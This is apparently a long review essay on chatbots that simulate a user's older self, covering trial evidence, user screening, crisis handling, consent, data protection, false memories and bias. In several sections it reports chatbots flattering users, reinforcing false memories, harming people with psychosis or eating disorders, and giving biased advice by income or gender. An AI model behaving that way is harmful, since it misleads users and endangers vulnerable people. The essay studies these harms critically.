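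Some of the trial's statistics also don't match its final sample size. The test for anxiety has 3 and 376 degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of groups and participants. With four groups, 376 implies 380 participants, 36 more than the final sample. The tests for self-reflection and insight have the same mismatch. The researchers may have run some tests before removing everyone they excluded, which might make little difference to the results. But reduced anxiety is one of the trial's two main findings, so anyone relying on it to approve a product should ask for a corrected analysis.

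### Text, voice and avatar

If a simulated older self helps people because it feels real, a cloned voice and a moving face should help more than text. Albrecht and colleagues tested this with 92 people aged 18 to 40. They assigned 23 each to an older self presented as text, voice or a talking avatar, or to a neutral voice chatbot as the control. The control group also wrote down their future goals beforehand, so doing that probably doesn't explain the results.

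Continuity rose in all three older-self groups. After adjustment for starting scores, text users ended 0.60 points above the control group, avatar users 0.74 and voice users 0.76. The three formats did not differ reliably. With groups this small, the trial could have missed a moderate advantage for one format, so it doesn't prove that they are equally good, but it gives designers no reason to collect a voice recording.

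The emotional results are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Albrecht and colleagues write that all three formats improved emotional well-being and motivation compared with the control, but when they compared the groups directly and corrected for the number of tests, they found no effect on hope, motivation, anxiety or any other emotion they measured. The trial therefore did not reproduce the fall in anxiety from the 2024 trial, although it was small enough to have missed one. Some scores did rise within the older-self groups. Hope increased by 0.33 to 0.37 points in each, and motivation increased with text and voice, while hope did not change significantly in the control group. But a significant change in one group and not in another doesn't show that the groups differ.

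People who found the conversation more persuasive gained more in continuity, with a correlation of 0.39, so differences in perceived persuasiveness account for about 15% of the differences in benefit. Albrecht and colleagues treat persuasiveness as a predictor of whether the system works, but they measured it after the conversation, at the same time as the benefit, so people who enjoyed the session may have rated everything highly. If persuasiveness does cause the benefit, designers face a tradeoff, because making the older self more effective would also make it better at steering people.

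### Replies from a person and replies from a model

Jeon and colleagues made the most relevant comparison. Their 36 participants in Seoul filled in the three-year profile, then each wrote a letter to that future self. Twelve then wrote the reply themselves, twelve received a reply from a language model, and twelve chatted with a simulated future self for about 15 minutes.

All three groups improved on every main measure immediately afterwards, and none improved significantly more than the others. A week later, people still had a clearer picture of their future, clearer career goals and less career stress, but average continuity, which had risen from 5.19 to 5.69, had fallen back to 5.33. Twelve people per group are far too few to show that the methods work equally well. No group skipped the exercise, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions again, or from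 the profile and first letter that everybody wrote.

People who received the model's letter were more satisfied with the exercise than those who wrote their own. They also felt more immersed in the imagined future, though that difference narrowly missed significance. Chat users scored lowest on both measures. In interviews, letter recipients told Jeon and colleagues that they reread the text and thought about it, while chat users tended to treat the character as a careers adviser. If a designer wants a model to supply part of the imagined future, a single letter looks more promising than a conversation. A letter also has a fixed end, and somebody can check it before the user reads it.

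Writing the reply was harder. Some participants couldn't picture their lives in three years, and one worried that the letter might be "a rosy fantasy". That worry is useful because a person who has just invented a future knows how little evidence supports it. But one person who received a model-written letter found it more specific than their own and thought their life could really look like that.

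The sample letters in the paper also differ in tone. One participant wrote a reply in which the future self is bored at work at times, hasn't met anyone special and hasn't yet started the planned business. The model's sample reply describes a tiring job, but also happy moments with a partner and no regrets. The researchers chose one example of each, so the letters only illustrate the difference, but they suggest that people may be able to write themselves a realistic future.

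In a larger trial, young adults spent four days on a career reflection programme, either talking with a GPT-4o chatbot or answering nearly identical questions on a static web form. The chatbot did not play an older self. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the second of two studies, which 224 people completed, the chatbot group ended less committed to their career plans, more doubtful about them and with a weaker sense of purpose than the form group. These differences were small, with standardised effects of 0.04 to 0.08. A month later, the chatbot group was exploring a wider range of careers, which could help someone who has settled too early.

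The researchers then read the conversations to look for an explanation. The form asked for each decision once, while the chatbot asked again when people hesitated, and the people it pressed most ended up with the most doubt. Their doubt may have come first and prompted the repeated questions. Still, a form that accepts vague answers lets people remain undecided, while a simulated older self that keeps asking what they have chosen could pressure them to decide.

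The two studies of Future Me had no comparison group, so they are better evidence of what users disliked than of benefit. In the first, 20 postgraduates texted with the chatbot for 15 minutes. Most said it made their goals or options clearer (85%) and prompted reflection by asking questions (80%). But 70% felt they had to lead the conversation, and 60% (50% in the paper's abstract) called the replies formulaic or too general.

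In the second, week-long study, average stress fell from 20.25 to 17.67 on a standard questionnaire, a change that could be due to chance. Students liked the chatbot's reflective questions when they were worrying about life after university, but found them time-consuming and an extra burden when they were under pressure from a dissertation. Dechant and colleagues conclude that future-oriented conversation suits broad life decisions better than acute stress.

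### Matching the tool to the aim

For a brief lift in mood, a letter to or from the future self is enough to start with. Such letters have reduced negative feelings and increased positive ones, while Future You only reduced negative ones. For clarifying career goals, a written profile and a letter exchange did about as well as a simulation in the small Korean study, and the larger career trial is another reason to prefer a form to a chatbot. People under acute stress need practical help or another person, and shouldn't have to discuss the next 30 years first.

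To increase retirement saving, employers and governments should first consider enrolling people automatically and letting them opt out. Robalino and colleagues acknowledge that this greatly increases the number of people who save. Where automatic enrollment isn't possible, an aged photo of the user next to a payment link is a cheap addition with a small and uncertain effect. Nobody has shown that talking to a simulated older self makes people save more. These studies also don't support using one to improve grades or break bad habits.

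A simulation is easiest to justify for people who have tried the written exercise and can't picture anything. Several participants in the Korean study were in that position, and some of those who received the model's replies said they saw possibilities they couldn't have imagined alone. Even then, a designer can add help gradually, starting with the questionnaire and more specific writing prompts, then offering one model-written letter that the user can edit, and adding a text conversation only if the letter isn't enough. One chat user valued the simulated older self because they knew nobody in their chosen profession. An introduction to someone with experience of the job, which the model lacks, would serve that user better.

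A conversation may also be worth testing when the specific aim is to make the future self feel more similar, because Future You clearly did better than its own questionnaire on that measure. The developer should then compare the conversation with a letter rather than an empty control group, and choose the outcome that matters to users before the trial starts. In the 2024 trial, the conversation increased continuity by 0.20 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations, over the questionnaire. A trial would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size over a letter. It should also follow them for at least three months, since the gain in continuity faded within a week in Seoul and the fall in goal commitment in the FutureU pilot persisted at three months.

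## Choosing who may use it and protecting their data

The trials of simulated older selves enrolled adults, mostly in their twenties, through survey panels, social media and campus advertisements. Participants in the three MIT Media Lab trials were between 18 and 40. Unlike Dechant and colleagues, the MIT teams don't list current mental health problems among their exclusions, so their samples probably included some people with depression or anxiety. But they reported averages for whole groups, which can improve even if a few people get worse.

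In the closest thing to a clinical test, *Virtual reality intervention effects on future self-continuity and delayed reward preference*, 21 people recovering from substance use disorders met their future selves in virtual reality, and 18 were abstinent 30 days later. With only three relapses, the study can't show that the future self kept anyone abstinent, but it suggests that a diagnosis alone needn't exclude someone from using a simulation.

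### People an older self could harm

The best evidence for excluding anyone concerns people with suicidal thoughts. This evidence is surprising because having things to look forward to usually goes with lower risk. In *Intrapersonal Positive Future Thinking Predicts Repeat Suicide Attempts in Hospital-Treated Suicide Attempters*, O'Connor, Smyth and Williams (2014) asked 388 patients in Edinburgh what they were looking forward to, usually within a day of admission. Some answers concerned other people, achievements or money. Others, such as being happy, concerned only the patient, and the researchers call these intrapersonal.

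Over the next 15 months, 94 of the 367 patients in the analysis returned to hospital after another attempt or died by suicide. Each additional intrapersonal thought was associated with 25% higher odds of this, after adjusting for earlier attempts and current suicidal thoughts. For a patient at average risk, that is a rise from about 26% to 30%. O'Connor and colleagues suggest that patients may have felt more trapped when they failed to become the happier person they had imagined, though the researchers didn't measure this.

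A simulated older self is usually content with who it has become, so it supplies thoughts of this kind ready-made. Nobody knows whether a hopeful thought from software has the same effect as one the patient came up with, so the case for exclusion is an inference, though from a good study. In that study, patients who had more of these thoughts in hospital also felt less hopeless there, so testers who survey users straight after a session could record an improvement in someone whose later risk is higher.

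Low mood may also affect these users differently. In *The relationship between positive future thinking, entrapment, defeat and death-related mental imagery*, Köse, Evans and O'Connor (2025) asked 53 adults to list things they looked forward to, both before and after sad music and gloomy statements. The 30 with a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts listed fewer afterwards, while the other 23 did not. If a simulated older self invents a bereavement, as DeGeurin's did, it might therefore do more harm to a user with such a history.

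However, research reviewed in *Perceptions of Temporal Selves* links suicidal thoughts to weak continuity between past, present and future selves, so strengthening that continuity might help some people. This is a good reason to run a supervised clinical trial, but not to admit suicidal users to a public website.

The usual worry about adolescents is the effect on their identity. A 15-year-old who mentions medicine could meet a simulated older self who is a contented 60-year-old doctor, and treat a passing ambition as settled. This risk is an inference, but *Transdiagnostic and symptom‐domain associations between mental illnesses and future self‐connectedness* describes late adolescence and early adulthood as a critical period for envisioning goals and values.

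The evidence on young people and chatbots is more direct. *I am here for you* (2025) compared two scripted chatbot conversations with a student whose ideas classmates had ignored. One chatbot used warm, first-person language and expressed commitment, while the other was supportive but said that AI has no feelings. The warmer style appealed to adolescents, especially socially and emotionally vulnerable ones. An older self that says "I remember how that felt" goes further than the warm chatbot by claiming to have lived through the user's experience.

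Köse and colleagues also describe an earlier study of adolescents, *Defeat, Entrapment, and Positive Future Thinking*, in which the link between feeling trapped or defeated and having suicidal thoughts was strongest among those with more positive thoughts about the future. Until someone runs a careful trial with teenagers, 18 is a sensible minimum age, and MyFutureSelf's 9+ rating is hard to defend.

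The evidence on psychosis and eating disorders comes from chatbots that don't simulate an older self. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) started from 18 reported cases of severe harm. In some, chatbots had told people with managed schizophrenia that their diagnosis was wrong, or given calorie-restriction advice to people seeking help with an eating disorder. The researchers turned the cases into 2,160 scenarios and ran them on four language models. A fifth model classified 37% of the replies as making the situation worse. This figure doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the simulated users to become more ill.

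None of those chatbots played an older self, so the dangers specific to that role are inferred. A person who struggles to tell what is real would be talking to an aged version of their own face. Someone with anorexia might give a target weight as a hope for later life, and the model could describe reaching that weight as a happy memory.

It is less clear whether people with serious illnesses should use a simulated older self. In *The Double-Edged Nature of Patient-to-Patient Interactions in Digital Healthcare Communities*, some people with type 2 diabetes saw other patients' bad outcomes as their own future and stayed frightened. Others could picture a manageable future and calmed down more quickly. A hopeful older self might help the second group, but it would be cruel to show a 60-year-old self to someone who doesn't expect to reach 50.

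People can also grieve for a future they never had. *Grief and the non-death losses of Covid-19* sets out the philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe's view that grief is a loss of life possibilities, which can include a child never conceived. *Chronic pain and unrecognized grief* cites Ratcliffe's work on involuntary childlessness, in which people mourned the children and family roles they had imagined. Future You asked every older self for its happiest family stories. Nobody has studied how a user who has just learned that she is infertile would react to such stories, but they would probably distress her.

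### Screening before the questionnaire

The operator should screen users before they upload a photograph or describe a low point in their life, so that it never holds this material for people it turns away. The questions below adapt criteria from online mental health trials. Nobody has tested the cut-offs with users of simulated older selves.

| What to ask | When to decline | What to offer |
|---|---|---|
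| Age | Under 18 | An exercise without a chatbot, led by a teacher or counsellor |
| Thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm in the past two weeks | Any answer above "not at all" | A crisis line to call or text, and encouragement to tell someone today |
| The PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale | A score of 15 or more | Advice to see a doctor |
| Psychosis, now or in the past | Always, outside a clinical trial | Contact with the user's own clinician |
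| Eating disorder, now or recently | Always, outside a clinical trial | A specialist service |
| Life-limiting illness or a recent major loss | Let the user decide after a plain warning | A choice of age and forbidden topics, or no simulation |

The strict rule on suicidal thoughts comes from *Improving adherence to an online intervention for low mood*, a Dutch trial protocol. Other studies had looser rules. *Effect of an internet- and app-based stress intervention compared to online psychoeducation* excluded German students only if they scored above 1 on a similar question. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) enrolled people with depression or anxiety but excluded those with active suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Those programmes were meant to help distressed people, whereas a simulated older self offers a short-lived gain in continuity, so people who are turned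 away lose little.

The Dutch protocol also emails people the reason for their exclusion, which is kinder than an unexplained refusal. Mood changes, so returning users need to answer the screening questions again. *Effectiveness of the Wellness Together Canada Portal* checks participants every four weeks for 24 weeks and withdraws anyone who reports suicidal thoughts. People can also hide suicidal thoughts at screening and then describe a suicide attempt as their low point, so the software should check that answer before using it to write a life story.

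### When a user discloses a crisis

Dechant and colleagues told participants that the chatbot was not for crises and gave them support contacts beforehand. Their prototype couldn't detect distress, but a public system has to try, and indirect signs are the hardest to detect. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, reviewed the research for Crisis Text Line, a text-based crisis service. Chatbots have become much better at responding to explicit statements, but in one study they responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time to indirect ones, such as a message that mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges. Companion chatbots did worse than general-purpose ones. No study has followed young users over time to see whether chatbots raise or lower their suicide risk.

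A user who asks their simulated older self "Do I really make it to 60?" may just be curious, or may be hinting at something serious, such as suicidal thoughts. The software should check which it is.

The simulation should also drop the older-self role as soon as a user discloses a crisis, because the role implies that the user survived and, under the usual prompts, prospered. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) includes a mock-up in which a hopeful future self reassures someone who is afraid of hating life abroad. It says that the first weeks were strange, but there was a nice coffee spot, and that moving back is always possible. This reassurance does little harm when the worst outcome is moving back home. But for a user at immediate risk of suicide, the same role implies that she will survive. Nobody knows whether she will, and if she believes it, she has less reason to call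 anyone for help.

A workable sequence is:

1. Replace the aged face and cloned voice with plain text.
2. Explain that this is an AI program, that it doesn't know her future, and that her message sounded serious.
3. Ask directly whether she is thinking about suicide and whether she is in immediate danger.
4. Offer a button that calls or texts a local crisis service, show the emergency number, and help her write to someone she trusts.
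5. Keep the plain conversation open until she leaves or a person takes over, and don't bring the older self back until she has passed screening again.

Clinicians should write the wording for steps 2 to 4 in advance, because a model may fail to detect when its own warm replies are unhelpful. Zuromski and colleagues describe tests in which chatbots overrated replies that sounded warm but that suicide experts judged inappropriate.

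One objection is that a user will feel abandoned if the simulation she has confided in, which has her own face, disappears during a crisis and is replaced by a phone number. Interviews that Zuromski and colleagues cite give this objection some support. None of the adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis reported using the crisis lines suggested to them, and some found the referral distressing.

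The program can drop the older-self character without ending the conversation. It can explain the change in the same window, and the consent page will have told the user that this might happen. Some people will probably close the page anyway, and researchers should measure how many. But if the program stayed in character, it would be comforting the user with an invented future in which they survived.

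The program should also avoid false alarms. Some chatbots have refused to answer "What is suicide?" A user should be able to mention a brother who died without triggering a crisis response. If a message is ambiguous, the program can step out of its role to ask one direct question, then let the user continue if the answer is no.

### What users should agree to

Participants in the first Future You trial agreed to anonymous use of their conversations and survey answers, and learned before the chat that they would meet a simulation. That leaves out a good deal. A clearer notice might read:

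> Software will make up your older self's memories. It cannot predict your future, and some of what it writes may be wrong or upsetting. In short studies, people on average felt more connected to their future selves afterwards. Nobody knows the effects of months of use. If you mention suicide or another crisis, the character will stop and the program will offer you help. [Company names] will process your answers. [Roles] can read your conversation until [date].

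The emotional warning should cover comfort as well as distress. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that users described warmth and solace, and that most found the chat artificial but not insincere. People evidently respond to the character even when they know it is artificial. The operator could check that users understand the simulation by asking one question, such as how the older self knows what happened in the user's career. Users who don't say that software made it up should see the explanation again.

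The service should ask separately for consent to research use, model training and marketing, and a user who refuses should keep her access. She also can't consent for other people. The questionnaire asks who matters most to her, so her partner and parents end up in the file without knowing it. First names or labels such as "my sister" are enough.

### A face, a voice and a low point in one file

Even ordinary chatbots build intimate profiles. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 "memories", the notes ChatGPT saves about a user for later conversations, from data donated by 80 people. ChatGPT had saved 96% of them without a request the researchers could detect. About 52% of the memories contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in major career decisions. About 35% of participants had health information saved, although OpenAI's stated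 policy is not to save sensitive details unless the user asks. These figures are approximate because another language model labelled the memories, and it agreed with human annotators on personal data only 74% of the time.

Data protection matters most for people who create an older self in a general-purpose chatbot. The chatbot may keep a record of their low point in its memory, which may influence unrelated conversations months later. Dash and colleagues found that 84% of memories directly reflected what the user had said. But role-play could produce worse errors if the chatbot saved an invented divorce as a fact. Users can switch memory off before they start, or review and delete what the chatbot saved.

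A dedicated system collects such material on purpose, in well under an hour. The original Future You template had a blank for the user's sexual orientation, which European data protection law treats as a special category alongside health. The character rarely needs this detail, so the designer can leave the blank out. Removing the user's name doesn't make the file anonymous, because a town, a job and a low point in their life may be enough to identify them.

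The user's data also ends up in several places. The first system sent conversations to a Google Sheet, which is convenient for analysis but easy to copy. The 2025 version sent the photograph, voice recording and life story to tools from three companies. Deleting an account therefore has to remove suppliers' copies, exports and backups. An operator can test this by creating a dummy user, deleting it, and searching every supplier's account for the voice and photo.

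By default, the operator could delete the original photo once the aged one exists, the voice recording once the voice clone exists, and the clone when the session ends. It could keep the user's life story only if the user asks to return. Researchers who need transcripts can store them apart from names and contact details, with a fixed deletion date.

Personal data can be reused without bad intentions. Albrecht and colleagues compared language models using anonymised profiles from their own database. This is a sensible way to test a system, but people who described their low points in order to meet their older selves may not expect their profiles to be used for testing. Training a model on their stories is harder to undo, since deleting the file doesn't remove what the model has learned. The file should never be used for marketing, because it lists what the user fears and wants most.

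The worst theft would include both the voice clone and the life story. A caller who sounds like the user and knows her mother's name and her worst year could convincingly ask her family for money. This is an inference, since there are no reported cases involving simulated older selves. After such a theft, the user couldn't change her voice the way she would change a password. A text-only simulation avoids this problem because it doesn't need a voice clone.

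An operator that still wants to offer a cloned voice should block downloads of the clone and limit which staff can generate speech with it. It should also make sure the voice belongs to the user. Albrecht et al. and Poonsiriwong et al. both asked participants to upload a recording, and participants in the decision study read a standard paragraph. Asking the user to read a randomly chosen sentence aloud on the spot would make it harder to clone an ex-partner's voice from old messages. If a clone leaks, the operator should tell the user the same day and suggest agreeing on a code word with family.

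## Keeping the imagined future realistic

A user of Future You types in what she hopes for, and within minutes a character with her own aged face tells her that it happened. Her chances of getting it are the same as when she typed it, but she can understand this and still leave the conversation expecting more from life than before.

Users seem to care most about what their older selves have achieved, which is the part of the simulation with the least evidence behind it. In the decision study, Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked people what they had valued in their older selves. Concrete achievements and overall satisfaction with life came first, averaging 5.85, followed by a sense of purpose (5.70), realistic looks (5.33) and emotional connection (5.01). People who want to know whether they'll succeed therefore pay the most attention to made-up successes.

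Detail can make those successes seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, psychologists asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. People then tended to rate the victory they had imagined as more likely. A simulated older self supplies far more detail than that exercise did. It may have the same effect, but the published trials don't report how likely users thought they were to achieve their goals before and after the conversation.

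The model may also be sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Chatbots tend to accept the premise of what users tell them, as Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* points out. If a user writes that she wants to be a novelist, the premise is that she can finish a novel and sell it. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) describes a Reddit user who had read too much into a conflict with a colleague. ChatGPT called the user's feelings completely justified and praised their bravery. The researchers searched for posts about flattery and similar behaviour, so their examples illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

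People can trust an adviser even when they notice its flattery. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, another person or nobody. Participants rated the AI advisers as more sycophantic than the human ones, but also as more rational, trustworthy and convincing. Their donations, however, were no different. This is somewhat reassuring about behaviour, but a donation is a small, one-time decision, whereas an inflated expectation can last for years before anyone acts on it.

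### Memories of things that never happened

People who imagine a childhood event that never took place tend to become more confident that it happened, an effect psychologists call imagination inflation. Since the future hasn't happened yet, the risk is that a user will misremember her own past, and chatbots can contribute to that.

The best experiment comes partly from the group behind Future You. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Everyone except a control group then answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One of these was about a camera where the robbers had parked their car, although they had arrived on foot. Each person answered through a survey form, a chatbot with a fixed script, or a language-model chatbot that the researchers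 had instructed to agree with the person's answers and elaborate on them.

| Group | False memories straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Survey form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |

The percentages are the shares of the five misleading points that people in each group remembered wrongly. The false memories the chatbot induced lasted the week, but the control group made more mistakes by then, so the gap between the groups shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16. People in the chatbot group were still more confident in their false memories than the control group was. People with less experience of chatbots were more susceptible.

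The chatbot in this experiment was instructed to reinforce mistakes, and the questions were about strangers in a video. People know their own lives much better, but researchers have also persuaded people of false events from their own childhoods. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of eight such studies with 423 participants, in which 30.4% formed a false memory. The rate was 46.1% when the suggestion included personal information and participants were asked to imagine the event but weren't shown a photo of it. A conversation with a simulated older self also combines personal information with a lot of imagining.

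The risk is greatest when the older self talks about the user's present. In the decision study, the template prompted older selves to recall having doubts about their decision at the user's age. A user who had no such doubts might later believe that she did. The older self might also "remember" loving science since she was eight, and the user could repeat that in a job interview without knowing where it came from.

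This harm is easier to prevent than most. The designer can forbid the model to invent events from before the day of the conversation, so the character can only repeat what the user wrote about her life so far. A tester can then check every statement about her past against her questionnaire.

### Pleasant fantasies and effort

*Mind wandering via mental contrasting as a tool for behavior change* summarises research by the psychologist Gabriele Oettingen and her colleagues on people who daydream about success. Overweight women who had more positive fantasies about losing weight lost fewer pounds over the following year. Physical therapists judged that hip replacement patients with more positive fantasies about their recovery had recovered less well two weeks after the fantasies were measured. Positive fantasies were also associated with lower exam grades, less success in starting a relationship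 and, over two years, a harder move from education into work.

Most of these results are correlations, so the daydreaming may not be the cause. A patient whose hip is healing badly may have more reason to daydream. But in experiments, people who were led to have positive fantasies coped less well with everyday life afterwards than people in control groups. One explanation is that fantasizing about a goal gives people some of the satisfaction of reaching it, so they have less reason to work for it.

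Expecting to succeed has a different effect from fantasising about it. *When Aspirations Exceed Expectations* recounts a study by Oettingen and Doris Mayer in which students who fantasised more about doing well in an exam did worse, while those who expected to do well did better. People usually base expectations on evidence, such as earlier grades or hours of revision. A simulated older self blurs this distinction by presenting a fantasy as a report of what happened. A student who talks to one could come to expect a pass without having revised any more.

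However, a meta-analysis cited in *Life Crafting as a Way to Find Purpose and Meaning in Life* found that writing about one's best possible self makes people more optimistic. Exaggerated beliefs about oneself can also help in a crisis. *Optimism, Agency, and Success* describes research in which bereaved people with unrealistically positive views of themselves adapted better to losing a spouse. The same article describes students with illusions about their academic ability who felt better than their classmates at first, but became less engaged with their studies and lost self-esteem over time. A survey at the end of a ten-minute chat would miss such delayed harm.

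The first *Future You* trial found no detectable effect on optimism, which counts against the idea that one conversation makes people more optimistic in general. However, a user could still become much too confident about her novel without becoming more optimistic about life as a whole.

Oettingen's alternative to pure fantasy is mental contrasting, in which people imagine the future they want and then the main obstacle to it in their present life. A student might picture passing an exam and then picture her phone, which she checks every few minutes. The order matters, and so does choosing a present obstacle, because she can see from it what to do today.

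*Goal Commitments and the content of thoughts and dreams* reports that people who imagined both the goal and the obstacles were more committed and performed better, given their chances of success, than people who imagined only the pleasant side or only the unpleasant one. The research covered finding work, studying abroad, grades and relationships. According to *The Self-Regulation of Conformity*, the exercise strengthens effort when the person can overcome the obstacle. Otherwise it may weaken effort, as it perhaps did in the FutureU pilot.

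### Should the older self have bad news?

Most of this research is consistent with Anne Wilson's warning that a chatbot could reinforce unattainable fantasies. She also told Science News that AI tools tend to flatter. The decision study, however, left out bad futures to avoid distressing people.

Both sides have a point, but neither has direct evidence. No trial has compared a wholly successful older self with one who has had setbacks. Poonsiriwong and colleagues can't say how users would have reacted to a bad future because they didn't show them one.

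Research on mental contrasting suggests that a simulated older self need not present a future that is simply good or bad. Imagining a goal together with its obstacles worked better than imagining only the bad side, so the designers were right not to make their older selves gloomy. But the older selves could still mention obstacles, which are much milder than a ruined life. Hearing "I failed the licensing exam the first time" gives a user something to prepare for. The model has no grounds for telling her that her mother died or that she went bankrupt, and she would dread either one.

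A reasonable default would be an older self who has met ordinary difficulties that the user could do something about now, but no invented tragedies. Someone weighing a decision also needs to hear how each option could go wrong. Science News reports that the philosopher Ruth Chang, of the University of Oxford, is developing a chatbot for hard choices that takes people through how their options might turn out well or badly. Her exercises take hours, and users may conclude that they aren't ready to decide. Unlike a seven-minute conversation, that pace gives people time to absorb bad news.

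The designers' concern applies most to people who already feel low. The evidence in the previous section suggests that positive thoughts about oneself can also be associated with later risk in suicidal patients, so neither a cheerful nor a sober version of the older self can replace screening.

### Possible You and the feeling of realism

One later system did include difficulties. In *Possible You*, Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues built a career tool that offers each user six future selves. Three have careers the user named, and a language model infers the other three careers from the user's answers. Each self has a portrait and a first-person story that covers the best part of the career, a hard part and advice on how to get there. The stories also draw on sources such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes pay and job prospects by occupation.

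The researchers tested it on 209 people aged 18 to 24. One group met six future selves and another met one. A third group read about six careers in the third person and a fourth read about one, both without portraits of themselves. A control group explored the Bureau of Labor Statistics website.

People who found what they saw more realistic reported more hope, more continuity with their future selves and more commitment to a career. The link with career commitment was the strongest (a regression coefficient of 0.56, compared with 0.46 for hope and 0.39 for continuity). Pataranutaporn and colleagues advise designers to aim for perceived realism, but acknowledge that they measured it without manipulating it and that the causation could run the other way. Someone who already feels close to her future self may find any picture of it more believable. Albrecht and colleagues found a similar correlation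 between realism and gains in continuity, with the same limitation.

A more serious problem with targeting perceived realism is that the questions measured how authentic the future felt, which has little to do with how likely it was. A developer who tunes a system until users find it realistic could end up with very convincing stories about lives those users are very unlikely to lead.

The paper's example shows how this can happen. An 18-year-old in her final year of high school, who studies physics and arts, wants to be an astronaut, a video game designer or a travel writer. Her astronaut self describes studying aerospace engineering, joining a space agency, passing selection and walking in space. Asked about the hardest part, it describes adapting to zero gravity and isolation. Only astronauts face that obstacle. Almost everyone else who wants the job faces selection, which the story covers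 in half a sentence, with no figure for how many applicants succeed.

For mental contrasting, the obstacle would have to be something in the student's life now, such as her maths grade. Naming the jobs that people with the same degree usually get would also help her see the engineering course as worthwhile even if the space agency rejects her.

The study gives some support to showing several futures. People who saw six options ended with more future self-continuity than the control group (a coefficient of 0.78, p = 0.025), while people who saw one did not clearly differ from the control group. But the six-option group combined people who met six older selves with people who read about six careers in the third person, so the benefit may come from reading about several careers, whether or not users see their own faces. Compared with the control group, career commitment was slightly higher among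 people who saw one option and slightly lower among those who saw six, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

Some participants said the profiles seemed fake, and one found their portrait funny. The system ran on GPT-3.5 and an early image generator. Current models would produce fewer such flaws, so users would lose a useful reminder that the future they are shown is fictional.

### Bolder futures for richer people

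A future that seems realistic for one user can be a stereotype that discourages another. In preliminary research that Adrian Camilleri, a behavioural scientist at the University of Technology Sydney, discussed with Science News, a chatbot encouraged hypothetical people with higher incomes to aim high and think long term, but advised those with lower incomes to take fewer risks and look for stability. Camilleri also said that AI could broaden people's perspective with unusual advice.

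His description closely matches the findings of Ngangoue, Schotter and Wang (2026) in *Life's Big Decisions in the Age of AI*. They asked ChatGPT for advice on decisions such as marriage, children and education, and varied the social background of the person seeking advice. The advice tended to confirm the choices that low-income groups already make, but tended to prompt high-income groups to reconsider theirs. Even when ChatGPT recommended the same choice to both, it gave them different reasons.

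Some of this caution may be sensible, since a failed business does more harm to someone without savings. But a poorer student who wants to study medicine already gets enough cautious advice, and a simulation of her older self would present it as if it came from experience.

Labels alone can change a model's advice. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of people's investments GPT-5.2 recommended putting into shares. About two-thirds of the difference between its recommendations to men and women came from differences in the prompts they wrote, and the rest came from the gender label on otherwise identical prompts. Taha Choukhmane told MIT Sloan that the model's advice might reflect reasonable inferences, for example from women's longer average lifespan, or biases learned from its training data. He would like models to flag such assumptions to users.

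Neither study tested simulated older selves, but these systems collect information that could trigger the same differences. The original questionnaire asked for pronouns, location and finances. A developer can check for bias by submitting the same questionnaire many times and changing only the name, the pronouns or the family's income. The system shows bias if it makes a cleaner's daughter a nurse and a surgeon's daughter a doctor when both wrote that they want to study medicine. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also recommend regular audits of which careers a model assigns to which groups.

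Adding statistics for realism can make this worse. Women earn less than men in many occupations, so a model that uses the most specific figures available could give a woman a lower salary at 60 than a man. It's better to use figures for the occupation and the place, which the user can choose, than figures for her gender or class. A user who wants to know how people with her background have fared can ask.

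### How users see themselves

A simulated older self can change not only what a user expects to happen to her but also who she thinks she is. There is even less direct evidence on this change in self-image than on the change in expectations.

One risk is that the user narrows her identity to fit the story. A 20-year-old who likes biology, drawing and arguing with people could become a teacher, an illustrator or a lawyer. If the only older self she meets is a retired biology teacher who describes teaching as what she was always meant to do, she may start to see drawing as just a hobby. Albrecht and colleagues' concern that the algorithm could become the author of the life story applies here, because the model chooses which of her answers to build a life around, even if it says nothing false about her.

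The first Future You paper suggested that talking with a simulated older self might counter the end-of-history illusion, people's tendency to underestimate how much they will change. In the research that named the illusion, more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 either described how much they had changed in the past ten years or predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, the reported changes were larger than the predicted ones.

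The developers noted that users saw their older selves living different lives with the same values and beliefs, and argued that this helps people see that their core identity can remain. But research on the end-of-history illusion found that people underestimate how much their values and personality will change, as well as their tastes. An older self with a new house but the same values as the 25-year-old user repeats that mistake. To counter it, at least one older self should have changed its mind about something that matters to the user now.

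Self-concept clarity is how clear and stable a person's view of herself is. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) cites a study in which people who were more attached to their chatbot had a less clear view of themselves but reported greater wellbeing. Because the study surveyed everyone only once, it can't show whether attachment made people's view of themselves less clear or people with a less clear view became attached more easily. The study concerned chatbots in general, but the question is more pressing with a simulated older self, because users might confuse its opinions with their own. A simple precaution is to ask users to write down what they want before the conversation, then show them their own words afterwards.

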